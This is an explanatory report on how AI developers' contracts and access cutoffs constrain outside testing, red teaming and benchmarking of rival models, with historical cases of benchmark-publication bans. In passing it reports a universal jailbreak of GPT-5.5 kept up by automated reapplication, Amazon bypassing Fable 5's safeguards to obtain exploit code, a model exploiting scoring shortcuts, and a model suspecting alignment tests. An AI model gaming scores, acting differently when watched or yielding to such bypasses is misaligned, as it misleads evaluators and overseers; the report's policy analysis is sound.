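# Terms of Service and API Cutoffs as Obstacles to Testing Rival AI Models

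## How outsiders test an AI model, and what the contract controls

Companies that develop large AI models mostly sell access to a model rather than the model itself. A customer opens an account, accepts the developer's terms of service and sends requests to a system running on computers that the developer or a partner controls. The terms govern how the customer may use the system and the text it returns. Leading developers forbid customers to use either to build a competing product. They can close a customer's account over a breach of the terms or for commercial reasons alone.

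Developers aim these rules mostly at copying and misuse, but the rules also bind testers. University researchers, specialist testing organisations, businesses choosing a supplier and other AI companies all need the same kind of account as other users to find out how capable or dangerous a model is. Researchers had already worried about losing access, and the issue became a practical dispute in 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut off first the coding-tool maker Windsurf and then OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

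### Closed models and open weights

A model's weights are a very large file of numbers that holds everything the model has learned, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model does not share the file. Outsiders can instead use the developer's chat app or its API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests and which the developer can meter, slow down or shut off. They can also buy the same access from a cloud company that resells it. Or they can use a product that another firm has built on the model, in which case that firm holds the account and the user may have no contract with the developer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, was sold through Anthropic's own platform and apps and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the company's *Redeploying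 Fable 5* (2026).

A developer can end a tester's access, however the tester got it. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. A researcher halfway through testing it would have had to stop for more than two weeks, whatever the contract said.

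Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of access that runs from models outsiders cannot use at all, through API-only models such as Claude 4, to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 near the most open end. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer can no longer monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. People download OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A licence may still restrict what people do with their copies, but no one can enforce it by switching the model off.

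That worries people concerned about misuse, but it is very convenient for testers, who face access cutoffs only with closed models. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a downloaded model does not change, so a second team can test it again later.

### Four activities that look alike from the developer's side

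Benchmarking means running a fixed set of tasks on a model and scoring the answers, usually to compare models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, uses it to estimate an AI system's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks the system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a human. The score alone can mislead. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the first estimate for its GPT-5.4 model was roughly 13 hours. METR's reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the scoring, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

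A safety evaluation is a test of whether a model behaves harmfully or could enable harm. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, put requests for help with preparing terrorist activity to a number of models. In its pilot, as an article in CTC Sentinel (2026) reports, almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help. (The organisation calls its test a benchmark, which is fair enough. A safety evaluation can take the form of a fixed set of scored tasks.)

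In red teaming, safety testers deliberately try to provoke failures in a model. Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute red-teamed the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards across many different requests. It worked across the malicious queries that OpenAI had supplied. The experts then wrote software that kept the pattern in place over long exchanges and reapplied it whenever the model blocked a request.

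Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and is not a form of testing. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when competitors do it to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, whose prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A large collection of such answers can teach another model to reason in the same style.

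Distillation belongs in this list because it uses the API in the same way as testing. The original technique required the stronger model's full set of probabilities for each next word, which commercial APIs do not expose, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Distillers instead send a great many prompts and save the text that comes back, as do benchmarkers and red teams trying a thousand variants of one attack. The difference is in what customers do with the saved answers afterwards, on their own computers, where the developer cannot look.

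Anthropic acknowledges that a single distillation prompt "may seem benign" but says that a campaign stands out by its high volume in a few areas, repetitive structure, and focus on capabilities worth copying. Many legitimate benchmarks fit much of that description. DeepSeek's campaign included having Claude grade answers against a rubric, and evaluators also commonly use one model to grade another's work.

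Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, built a monitor that checks only the content of requests and raises an alarm when a group of accounts looks more coordinated than ordinary groups of users did in earlier weeks. When harmless groups of 3 or 10 accounts worked through GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, the monitor raised the alarm in 79–80% of weeks, as often as it did for simulated distillation. The data were consumer chats from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rate may not carry over to a commercial API. Developers also have information beyond the content of requests. Anthropic traced the three labs it accused through internet addresses and the technical records attached to requests.

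A developer can use such evidence to identify who is asking. This helps a university or METR, whose names are reassuring, but does little for a rival lab testing openly from its own account, because its name is the reason for suspicion. Even the reassuring names have become somewhat less so. Anthropic says that fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, and it has tightened its checks on all of them.

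### Who tests, and why a rival is a special case

Customers often test models to decide which one to buy or to check whether a new version breaks their product. Academics test them for research. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research specialize in testing and build no competing models. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) argues for outside testing on the grounds that companies should not grade their own homework. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, makes a milder argument that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement the developer's expertise.

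Unlike most of these testers, a rival developer has staff who build and attack similar models every day, the computing budget for long tests, and a commercial reason to look for faults that a friendlier tester might not pursue. That commercial reason also makes its results suspect, because a rival gains if a fault sounds worse than it is. It also gains if the answers it collects end up in its own training data.

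Amazon's test of Fable 5 supports both the hope and the suspicion. Amazon trains models that compete with Anthropic's, but it also resells Claude through its cloud. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) puts its investment in Anthropic at no less than $13 billion. Days after Fable 5's release, Amazon's researchers bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter with White House officials and the Treasury secretary, and the export controls followed the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that it remained unclear why Amazon had decided to test the safeguards.

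The flaw was real enough that Anthropic trained a new filter to block it, but its severity is less clear. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outside specialists came to a similar view. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, who had spoken with the technical staffs involved, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had seen a copy of the findings, described prompts meant for defensive work. Stamos was not neutral either, since he was organising an open letter against the government's restriction.

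Anthropic's rebuttal used cross-lab testing, in which one developer tests another's model. It compared Fable 5 with models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Without access to those, Anthropic could have compared Fable 5 only with other versions of Claude, which would have left open whether other developers' models had the same weakness.

### What a tester needs

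Any tester, rival or not, needs permission to test, working access, assurance that the model being tested is the one the public gets, and freedom to publish the results. The developer's contract affects all four.

Permission matters most for red teaming, which largely involves making requests that a model's terms forbid. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited research into their models' weaknesses. A year later, a Stanford HAI brief by several of the same researchers found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for this research. Developers enforce these terms unevenly, and the harm is hard to measure because the tests that cautious researchers decide not to run leave no record. Even a developer that promises not to sue researchers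 may still suspend their accounts.

Working access means an account that stays open long enough and allows enough use for testing. Longpre and colleagues note that the threat of suspension particularly affects academics, because they often depend on the same account for unrelated work. A tight usage limit can also lead a tester to underestimate a model. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget in one of its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million.

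The depth of an evaluator's access also matters. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might block its release, and the model answered correctly. But OpenAI had also let Apollo read the model's intermediate reasoning, and in 52% of the samples that reasoning showed signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment. An ordinary customer would have seen only the answers. Most outside evaluators are in the same position as customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that only a select few get early or privileged access. The most generous arrangement in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) would give evaluators more than 20 business days and a view of the model's internals. The paper reports that no external evaluator had yet piloted such a view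 on a closed model.

Outsiders most easily overlook the need for assurance about which model they are testing. Companies change closed models without renaming them. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Hidden instructions and filters also alter a model's answers. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user so, which is called a visible fallback. Without the notice, a tester would unknowingly score the wrong model.

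A company that hosts a model could also quietly replace it to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy and a different model altogether. If the company sends only some requests to the substitute, an auditor can't detect the swap from any single reply. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a statistical test that takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in API charges. The auditor uses local hardware to score how typical the replies are of the advertised model. The trials used two models with open weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. This scoring requires a copy of the weights, so outsiders can't use it to test Claude or GPT and have to trust the developer about which model they are getting.

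Sometimes the tested model deliberately differs from the public product, and everyone involved knows it. In a post on outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) explains that some use lowered safeguards to measure the model's underlying capabilities. These tests are useful, but they don't show how the public product behaves, so OpenAI wants every report to state the exact model, settings and safeguards tested, according to its playbook.

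Evaluators with deeper access to a model tend to have less freedom to publish. Someone with an ordinary account can usually publish their findings unless the terms forbid it. Evaluators who see non-public material typically work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of that work. They add that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. An evaluator that hopes to test a company's next model therefore has a reason to be lenient with the current one, even if its contract lets it publish everything.

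## What the developers' contracts forbid

Most testers accept the developer's standard terms when they open an account rather than negotiate a contract. A business that buys API access to Claude agrees to Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which also bind it to a usage policy, a list of supported countries and extra terms for particular services. The commercial terms date from 17 June 2025 and still carried that date on 21 October 2026, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that monitors such documents. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. OpenAI's current agreement with businesses and developers took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), and an earlier version dates from May 2025.

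Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's May 2025 agreement mentions benchmarking, which some database and cloud companies explicitly restrict. Neither document grants a right to test. Customers get general permission to use the service, so testing is allowed unless one of the restrictions covers it.

### Competing-use clauses

Under Anthropic's commercial terms, a customer may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service". The clause lists two examples, training competing AI models and reselling the service, and makes an exception for what Anthropic has expressly approved. The grammar doesn't make clear whether the exception applies to everything or only to reselling. Because the ban depends on the customer's purpose, it can apply even if the competing product isn't an AI model and contains none of Claude's answers.

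The same sentence forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to build a competitor. If a rival lab paid an independent evaluator to test Claude and used the results to improve its own model, the evaluator might also be in breach.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement instead said customers could not "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". Output means whatever the model returns, so the clause restricts what customers do with the answers. It would not stop a company from using GPT to help design a chat app that competes with ChatGPT and runs on someone else's model, whereas Anthropic's clause would stop the same company from using Claude that way.

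OpenAI also made two exceptions. Customers could use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid service, and they could train models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they did not distribute or sell them. A tester might well want to use the second exception, because reading thousands of answers by hand is slow and a small model trained to tell refusals from harmful replies can do much of the sorting. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older version of the contract, contained nearly the same ban and the same exceptions.

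Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using outputs to train "an AI model" without prior authorisation, even if the model doesn't compete with Claude. It makes no exception for classifiers, so a university group would need permission to train a refusal detector on Claude's answers.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has the widest wording of the three. Its enterprise customers may not use a service to help develop, or help provide to others, "any product or service similar to or competitive with any Service". The word "help" takes in quite remote contributions, and a product can be similar to Grok without competing with it. Google's terms for its Gemini models are narrower and, like OpenAI's, limit the ban to competing models.

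Testers who buy access to the model through another company are still bound by these rules. Anthropic's March 2024 terms for customers who bought Claude through Google's Vertex cloud included the same ban on building competitors (Anthropic, 2024). Its current Usage Policy applies to people who use Claude through cloud companies, authorised resellers or other firms' products that include it.

### One rival lab, five uses

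Suppose a rival lab that sells its own chatbot and coding tool has ordinary paid accounts with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The table shows how each contract applies to five things the lab might do. For xAI, it covers only the competing-use clause.

| What the rival lab does | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) | xAI (enterprise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs safety prompts and publishes the results | **Allowed** if the lab leaves the safeguards alone. **Barred** if it jailbreaks Claude without authorisation. | **Allowed** in the main, but **barred** if the lab bypasses safety measures. Naming OpenAI on its website may need permission. | **Allowed**, since the lab is not developing anything. |
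| Compares scores for a launch chart | **Unclear**, probably allowed. The chart advertises a competing product but does not build it. | **Unclear**. The lab develops no model with the outputs, but a publicity clause restricts the use of OpenAI's name in marketing. | **Unclear**. A chart that helps to sell a product may "help provide" it. |
| Uses the scores to decide what to fix in its own model | **Unclear**, probably barred if that was why the lab ran the test. | **Unclear**. A score is not itself an output, but it comes from outputs and guides development. | **Barred**. The test helps the lab develop a similar product. |
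| Has its engineers write code with the rival's tool | **Barred** if the code is for the competing product. | **Barred** if the code helps to develop the competing model. **Allowed** for unrelated software. | **Barred** if the code helps to develop a similar product. |
| Trains its model on the outputs | **Barred** by both the commercial terms and the Usage Policy. | **Barred**, apart from the exceptions for in-house classifiers and OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. | **Barred**. |

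Google's narrower clause would also stop the lab from training its chatbot on Gemini's answers. The lab's engineers could probably use Gemini to write software unrelated to a model.

The contracts agree about training but differ most on whether a developer may use test scores to decide what to fix in its own model, which is also the most common reason to test another developer's model. Under Anthropic's clause, this seems to depend on the lab's purpose when it sent the requests. If the lab tested Claude for a public safety report and noticed afterwards that its own model failed the same prompts, it is not clear that it got access in order to build anything. If it ran the same prompts to decide what to fix, it probably did. Anthropic would see identical traffic in both cases, and the evidence of purpose would be in the lab's internal messages.

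OpenAI's clause avoids that problem, but its boundary is unclear because "develop" is broader than "train". A lab that learns only that GPT scored 80% and its own model 60% has hardly used GPT's answers to develop anything. It comes closer to breaching the clause if its staff read the better answers one by one to see what their own model should have written, and closer still if they rewrite those answers as training examples.

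The two approaches treat code differently. Read literally, OpenAI's terms bar an engineer at a rival lab from having its model write a script for the lab's next training run, because the script is an output used to develop a competing model. They don't bar a colleague from having it write the billing page. Anthropic's clause would cover both uses if customers use the billing page to pay for the competing chatbot. Coding of this kind was at issue when Anthropic cut off OpenAI in 2025.

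OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbade each party to put the other's name or logo on its websites or marketing materials without written permission. The clause seems meant to stop customers from advertising their relationship with OpenAI and probably has nothing to do with testing, but its wording would also cover a launch chart in which a lab ranks OpenAI's model below its own. A chart that used only the name "GPT-5.5" might be allowed, since that is the name of a product rather than a party. Anthropic's commercial terms put no matching limit on the customer.

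A lab that publishes whole answers as well as scores also needs some right to the text. OpenAI assigns customers whatever rights it has in the outputs. Anthropic does the same, but only "subject to Customer's compliance with these Terms". If the lab broke those terms to obtain an answer, Anthropic could argue that it never passed on its rights in that answer.

### Jailbreaks, scraping and reverse engineering

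A ban on building competitors poses little risk to independent evaluators and academics. The rules that protect the service itself are more likely to restrict their work, and those rules restrict red teams almost as soon as testing begins.

Anthropic's Usage Policy of November 2026 prohibits intentionally bypassing Claude's guardrails without the company's prior authorisation. This includes jailbreaking Claude or instructing it to produce harmful outputs. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement barred customers from acting to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and that clause made no exception for approved work. The list of restrictions in OpenAI's older Business Terms did not include this ban.

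The phrase "without prior authorization" is the closest Anthropic's policy comes to an exemption for approved testing, but it falls short of one. The policy does not specify who may apply for authorisation to jailbreak Claude, what Anthropic looks for or how long an answer takes. A well-known evaluator can presumably write to someone it knows at the company, but this is much harder for a graduate student with a new attack and no contacts.

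The policy describes a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Users whose legitimate work in these fields sets off Claude's filters can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. This may help someone measure what Claude can do in biology. But to test whether the ordinary safeguards work, a tester needs them switched on and needs permission to attack them.

Anthropic also exempts security research from its rules on hacking, provided that researchers own the system they are testing or have permission from its owner. This lets them use Claude to test a company's network. The exemption applies only to the section on attacks against computer systems, so it does not cover jailbreaking Claude, which another section bans. Government testers may be able to avoid that ban, because Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for "certain governmental customers".

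Testers who send harmful requests without any trick are in a less certain position. To find out whether a model will help a terrorist, as Tech Against Terrorism did, someone has to ask it for help with terrorism. Anthropic's policy forbids using Claude to facilitate violent extremism, which such a tester is not doing. But the policy also treats instructing the model to produce harmful outputs as a way of bypassing its guardrails, which could describe the test. Anthropic does state, however, that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation".

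Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that most of the November changes clarify existing rules. One addition prohibits sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models, which might worry anyone whose experiments involve insulting or threatening a chatbot for hours. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that the rule does not cover research on models.

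Account rules can also catch testers who mean no harm. Anthropic prohibits users from opening several accounts to avoid detection or get around its guardrails. A researcher might open a second, anonymous account to check whether the company treats a known critic differently, and that could look to Anthropic like evasion. The policy also forbids banned users from returning through someone else's account and forbids others from giving them access, so a professor who lends a login to a student Anthropic has banned risks losing the account.

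OpenAI's May 2025 agreement barred customers from extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services", and from getting around limits on the rate or amount of use. The ban on extraction does little to hinder testing through the API, because sending a benchmark and saving the answers is a normal use of the API. Running a script against the ChatGPT website is riskier, but a tester may have a good reason to do it. Most of the public uses ChatGPT rather than the API, and ChatGPT can have different hidden instructions and filters.

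Bans on reverse engineering are harder to apply to testers who want to know how a system works inside. OpenAI defined reverse engineering to include attacks that extract or steal a model, and any other attempt to discover the "underlying components" of its systems. That might cover getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, or using prompts to work out whether a separate filter reads the answers before the user sees them. Anthropic bans reverse engineering without defining it. Neither ban should matter to a tester who only scores a model's answers.

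### How a developer enforces the terms

Developers rarely need a court to enforce these rules, since they control access to the model. The enforcement steps are easiest to follow in the case of a university group that has been red-teaming Claude through the API.

Anthropic may first ask a customer for information. Its commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Anthropic may also send a warning. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a developer site, describes an Anthropic help page that ties API warnings to the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account. A red team that shares an account with the rest of its department therefore adds its prompts to the whole department's total.

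Under the Usage Policy, Anthropic needs only to "suspect that you may have violated" the rules before it warns a user or slows, limits, suspends or ends access. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* notes that the previous wording did not mention warnings or limits. Milder measures are welcome if they replace suspensions, but tight limits can spoil a test by lowering the model's scores.

The commercial terms set a slightly higher bar for suspension. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer or one of its users is breaking the law, the Usage Policy or the ban on building competitors. It may also suspend a customer over a risk to the service or an attack on it, a legal prohibition, or a material increase in the cost of providing the service. Anthropic need not give notice first, but it promises reasonable efforts to send written notice,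 and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. It accepts no liability for the customer's losses during the suspension, including lost data.

Written notice of a ban can explain very little. When Anthropic cut off a company called Belo, 60 employees lost access to Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the message did not explain which rule the company had broken, and that a Google form was the only way to respond. According to the post on the developer site, roughly 3.3% of appeals succeed, and about 0.12% of banned accounts are restored that way. The post is a weak source, and many of the banned accounts presumably belonged to spammers who deserved to lose them. A research group might have a better chance on appeal, but it would still have to wait for a decision.

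OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed suspension when the law required it, when a customer violated the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or when a "Security Emergency" made it necessary. A Security Emergency covered any use that could reasonably create a security risk or a credible risk of harm. OpenAI promised reasonable efforts to warn the customer first but could skip the warning where necessary. This was stricter than the old Business Terms, which let OpenAI suspend an account for a policy breach only if the breach was repeated or material. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, the current agreement still allows suspension when the law requires it, when there is a violation, or when it is needed to prevent harm.

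Termination ends the contract and usually takes longer than suspension. Anthropic can terminate for a material breach if it gives 30 days' notice describing the breach and the customer does not fix it in that time. It can also terminate for no reason with 30 days' notice, so it never has to prove that a rival broke the rules. It can terminate immediately only because of a legal prohibition. A tester could finish many evaluations in 30 days, but a suspension can take effect on the first day.

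OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also gave customers 30 days to fix a material breach. It gave OpenAI no general right to end it mid-term without a reason, although OpenAI could decline to renew. If OpenAI terminated over a breach, any minimum spending the customer had promised fell due immediately. OpenAI could also keep the prompts and answers that broke its restrictions, which would probably include a red team's best material, and share information about them where this was reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

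Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* give schools slightly less protection than its commercial terms give other customers. They contain the same ban on building competitors and the same rules on suspension, but they also let Anthropic terminate access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it believes there is misuse.

A customer who disputes any of these terms normally goes before an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision is binding. Under Anthropic's contract, the two sides first have 45 days to settle informally. Arbitration then takes place in San Francisco, or in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed 60 days for informal talks, and whoever started the arbitration paid the filing fees. Both contracts rule out class actions, so researchers with the same complaint cannot bring one case together. Both also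 allow some requests for court orders. Anthropic's contract lets either side seek one, while OpenAI's exception mainly covers orders to stop misuse of its services or infringement of intellectual property.

Even a customer who wins is unlikely to get much money. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and lost data, and limit each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For a university group that spent $2,000 on API calls, the most it could recover would be $2,000, and for a suspension it would probably get nothing. (The K-12 terms guarantee a ceiling of at least $100.)

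This limit also protects customers who break the rules. A lab that trained a competing model on Claude's answers could argue that it owed Anthropic no more than a year's API fees, although the limit applies only as far as the law permits. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, by contrast, the company could claim indirect losses such as lost profits when a customer broke the list of restrictions, and the overall ceiling did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. That exception is presumably meant for deliberate copying, but a red team that bypasses safeguards knowing that the agreement forbids it might have to persuade an arbitrator that the exception does not apply.

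### Should the wording be broad?

A developer has good reason to want a broad clause, since it cannot see what customers do with its model's answers. If the contract banned only training on those answers, the developer would have to prove what went into another company's training data before it could act. A ban on building competitors lets the developer infer a violation from who the customer is and what the customer asks for, and act while the copying is still going on.

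Copying is also cheap and easy to spread across many accounts. *Anthropic alleges large-scale distillation campaigns targeting Claude* (2026) reports the company's accusation that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated more than 16 million exchanges through around 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a keen individual user could easily reach.

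That case gives little support to the broad wording, though. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to those companies' subsidiaries abroad. The accounts were fraudulent and the answers were allegedly used for training, so everything Anthropic complained of was already covered by much narrower rules. A wider definition of competition will not deter people who lie about who they are, and it mostly affects companies that use their own names and read the contract.

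ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products* points out that Anthropic's terms do not define "competing product or service", which leaves those companies with real uncertainty. A customer that has sold a product for years may also become a competitor, without any change to the contract, if Anthropic starts to sell something similar. ConductAtlas counts this type of clause on 267 of the 352 platforms it tracks, but the category is evidently loose, since the comparisons it offers include Mailchimp's rule about products in demand because of Covid-19. The count is therefore weak evidence that customers have learned to live with such clauses.

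Some routine terms in Anthropic's contract add to the uncertainty. Courts often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, but here both sides agree to treat neither as the drafter. Failing to enforce a right does not waive it, so a lab can't safely rely on Anthropic having tolerated its benchmarks for years. The written terms also replace all other understandings about the service, and only Anthropic's own updates or a document signed by both sides can change them. A blog post or an executive's remark welcoming safety tests by rivals would therefore be a weak basis for a testing programme.

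OpenAI's restriction on how outputs are used is easier to comply with, because a lab knows what it does with the answers and can keep them out of its training data. But it gives OpenAI less protection against a rival that studies its product closely and copies the ideas. A developer could also keep the broad ban and add an exception for evaluation and publication, as in proposals for safe-harbor terms. Under Anthropic's present terms, a rival that wants to be certain its testing is allowed has to ask Anthropic for written approval, and would probably have to disclose what it plans to test and why.

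## Bans on publishing benchmarks in database and cloud contracts

Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts don't mention benchmarking, but database companies have had rules about it since the 1980s. Many let customers run tests but not publish the results. The large cloud companies later adopted a compromise that AI developers could borrow, which lets customers test the vendor's products if they allow the vendor to test theirs.

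### The Wisconsin benchmark

In 1981 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was finishing an experimental database machine called DIRECT and wanted to measure its speed. No standard test existed, so he and two colleagues, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, wrote one. The test used made-up tables of 1,000 and 10,000 rows, and 32 queries that searched, combined, summarised and changed them. They ran it on commercial products as well as their own machine and published the results, naming the products.

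Oracle's database turned out to be very slow. In *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, Dyck (2002) reports DeWitt's recollection that Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, called the department chair and said, "You have to fire this guy," but the university did not fire him. In *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, DeWitt mentions only an unnamed chief executive who repeatedly complained to the chair that the test had treated his product unfairly.

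Oracle then added a licence term that banned publishing benchmarks of its databases, according to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021). Most other vendors copied this "DeWitt clause", although DeWitt told Dyck in 2002 that IBM still had not. Researchers often responded by hiding the names of the systems they compared. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* calls such clauses a major impediment to database research. Many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests, according to Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking*, a post for the database company PlanetScale, which used to have such a clause itself.

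DeWitt, who is not a neutral judge of his own benchmark, thinks it mattered because it named the systems it tested. Vendors whose weaknesses had become public had to improve their products, and the large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. The benchmark simulated only one user at a time. Two later benchmarks from Wisconsin simulated multiple users, but each covered only a single system, to avoid another fight, and vendors ignored them. DeWitt also suggests that they failed to catch on because they didn't reduce a system's performance to one number. The original didn't either, so the missing names are the better explanation.

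### New York against Network Associates

In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewall products, including Gauntlet from Network Associates, the company behind McAfee antivirus software. The magazine had apparently asked for permission to review Gauntlet and gone ahead after the company refused. Gauntlet did poorly, and Network Associates protested, quoting a notice on its disks and download page that barred customers from disclosing benchmark results or publishing reviews without its consent.

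New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated and sued the company, and the court ruled in January 2003. The opinion, in FindLaw's *People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, was based on the notice's wording. The notice introduced the bans as "other rules and regulations" and told customers to read a separate licence agreement, which stated that it was the whole contract but did not contain the bans. A customer who read both could reasonably conclude that some law or outside body prohibited reviews. The judge held that this could deceive people. That was enough under New York's law on deceptive business practices, so the attorney general did not have to show that the notice had deceived anyone.

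The court ordered Network Associates to stop selling software with the notice. The company also had to tell the attorney general 30 days before adding any other language that restricted the publication of tests. It argued that this requirement interfered with its freedom of speech, but the court disagreed. Spitzer had asked for a penalty of 50 cents for each copy sold with the notice, but the judge wanted a count of the copies before setting a figure. The company said it would appeal.

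The court objected to how the company presented its ban on reviews, but as FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) points out, it did not hold that such bans are always unenforceable. The attorney general would have had a much harder case against a company that put the same ban openly in its contract. The same would be true today of a case against an AI developer that did so.

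A 2002 amendment to the official text of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a proposed state law on software contracts, would have gone further. It would have voided terms that stop end users from lawfully discussing generally available software in public. Only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the act by early 2003. Critics doubted that a magazine reviewer would count as an end user. The amendment also covered only software in its "final form", which would exclude previews.

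Vendors' one reasonable argument for requiring permission was that reviewers might test an outdated version. Network Associates eventually replaced the notice in its new products with a request that testers contact the company first to check that they had the current version, though the attorney general found a licence printed in September 2001, after the supposed change, that still restricted publication. The argument about outdated versions is stronger for AI models, because developers can change them without renaming them. But testers can address it by publishing the version and the date, which doesn't require the developer's consent.

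### Intel's security update

In August 2018 Intel released new microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, to counter a security flaw called Foreshadow. The licence forbade users to "publish or provide any Software benchmark or comparison test results", or to let anyone else do so. The volunteers behind Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, could not realistically promise that no user would ever publish a speed test. ComputerBase's *L1 Terminal Fault* (2018) reports that they had the update ready on 8 August but could not distribute it under those terms.

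The Register's *Intel rips up microcode security fix license that banned benchmarking* (2018) attributes the ban to how much the fix could slow computers. Even with the new microcode, full protection for some systems meant switching off hyper-threading, which lets one processor core handle two streams of work. The software company Red Hat found that most of its tests ran up to 30% slower with hyper-threading off, and some slowed by 50% or more. Intel never explained the ban, according to bit-tech's *Intel backtracks on benchmark-banning microcode licence* (2018).

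Intel published a new licence without the ban on 23 August, two days after The Register reported on Debian's refusal. Intel was responding to the outcry, and no court or regulator had ruled against it, so the episode set no legal precedent. Debian had unusual leverage because Intel needed distributors to deliver the fix, and every day of delay left Intel's customers exposed. A university group puts no such pressure on an AI developer by refusing to test a model on the developer's terms, though a cloud company that resells the model might.

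### The cloud companies' compromise

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, allows benchmarking in clause 1.8 of its service terms, which it last updated on 11 May 2026. Customers "may perform benchmarks or comparative tests or evaluations" of its services, and the clause has no exception for competitors. Customers who run tests must disclose "all information necessary to replicate" them, both to AWS and in anything they publish. They also agree that AWS may test their products and publish the results "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks in the terms governing your products or services". Read literally, the clause applies both conditions to any customer that runs a test, even if the customer doesn't publish the results.

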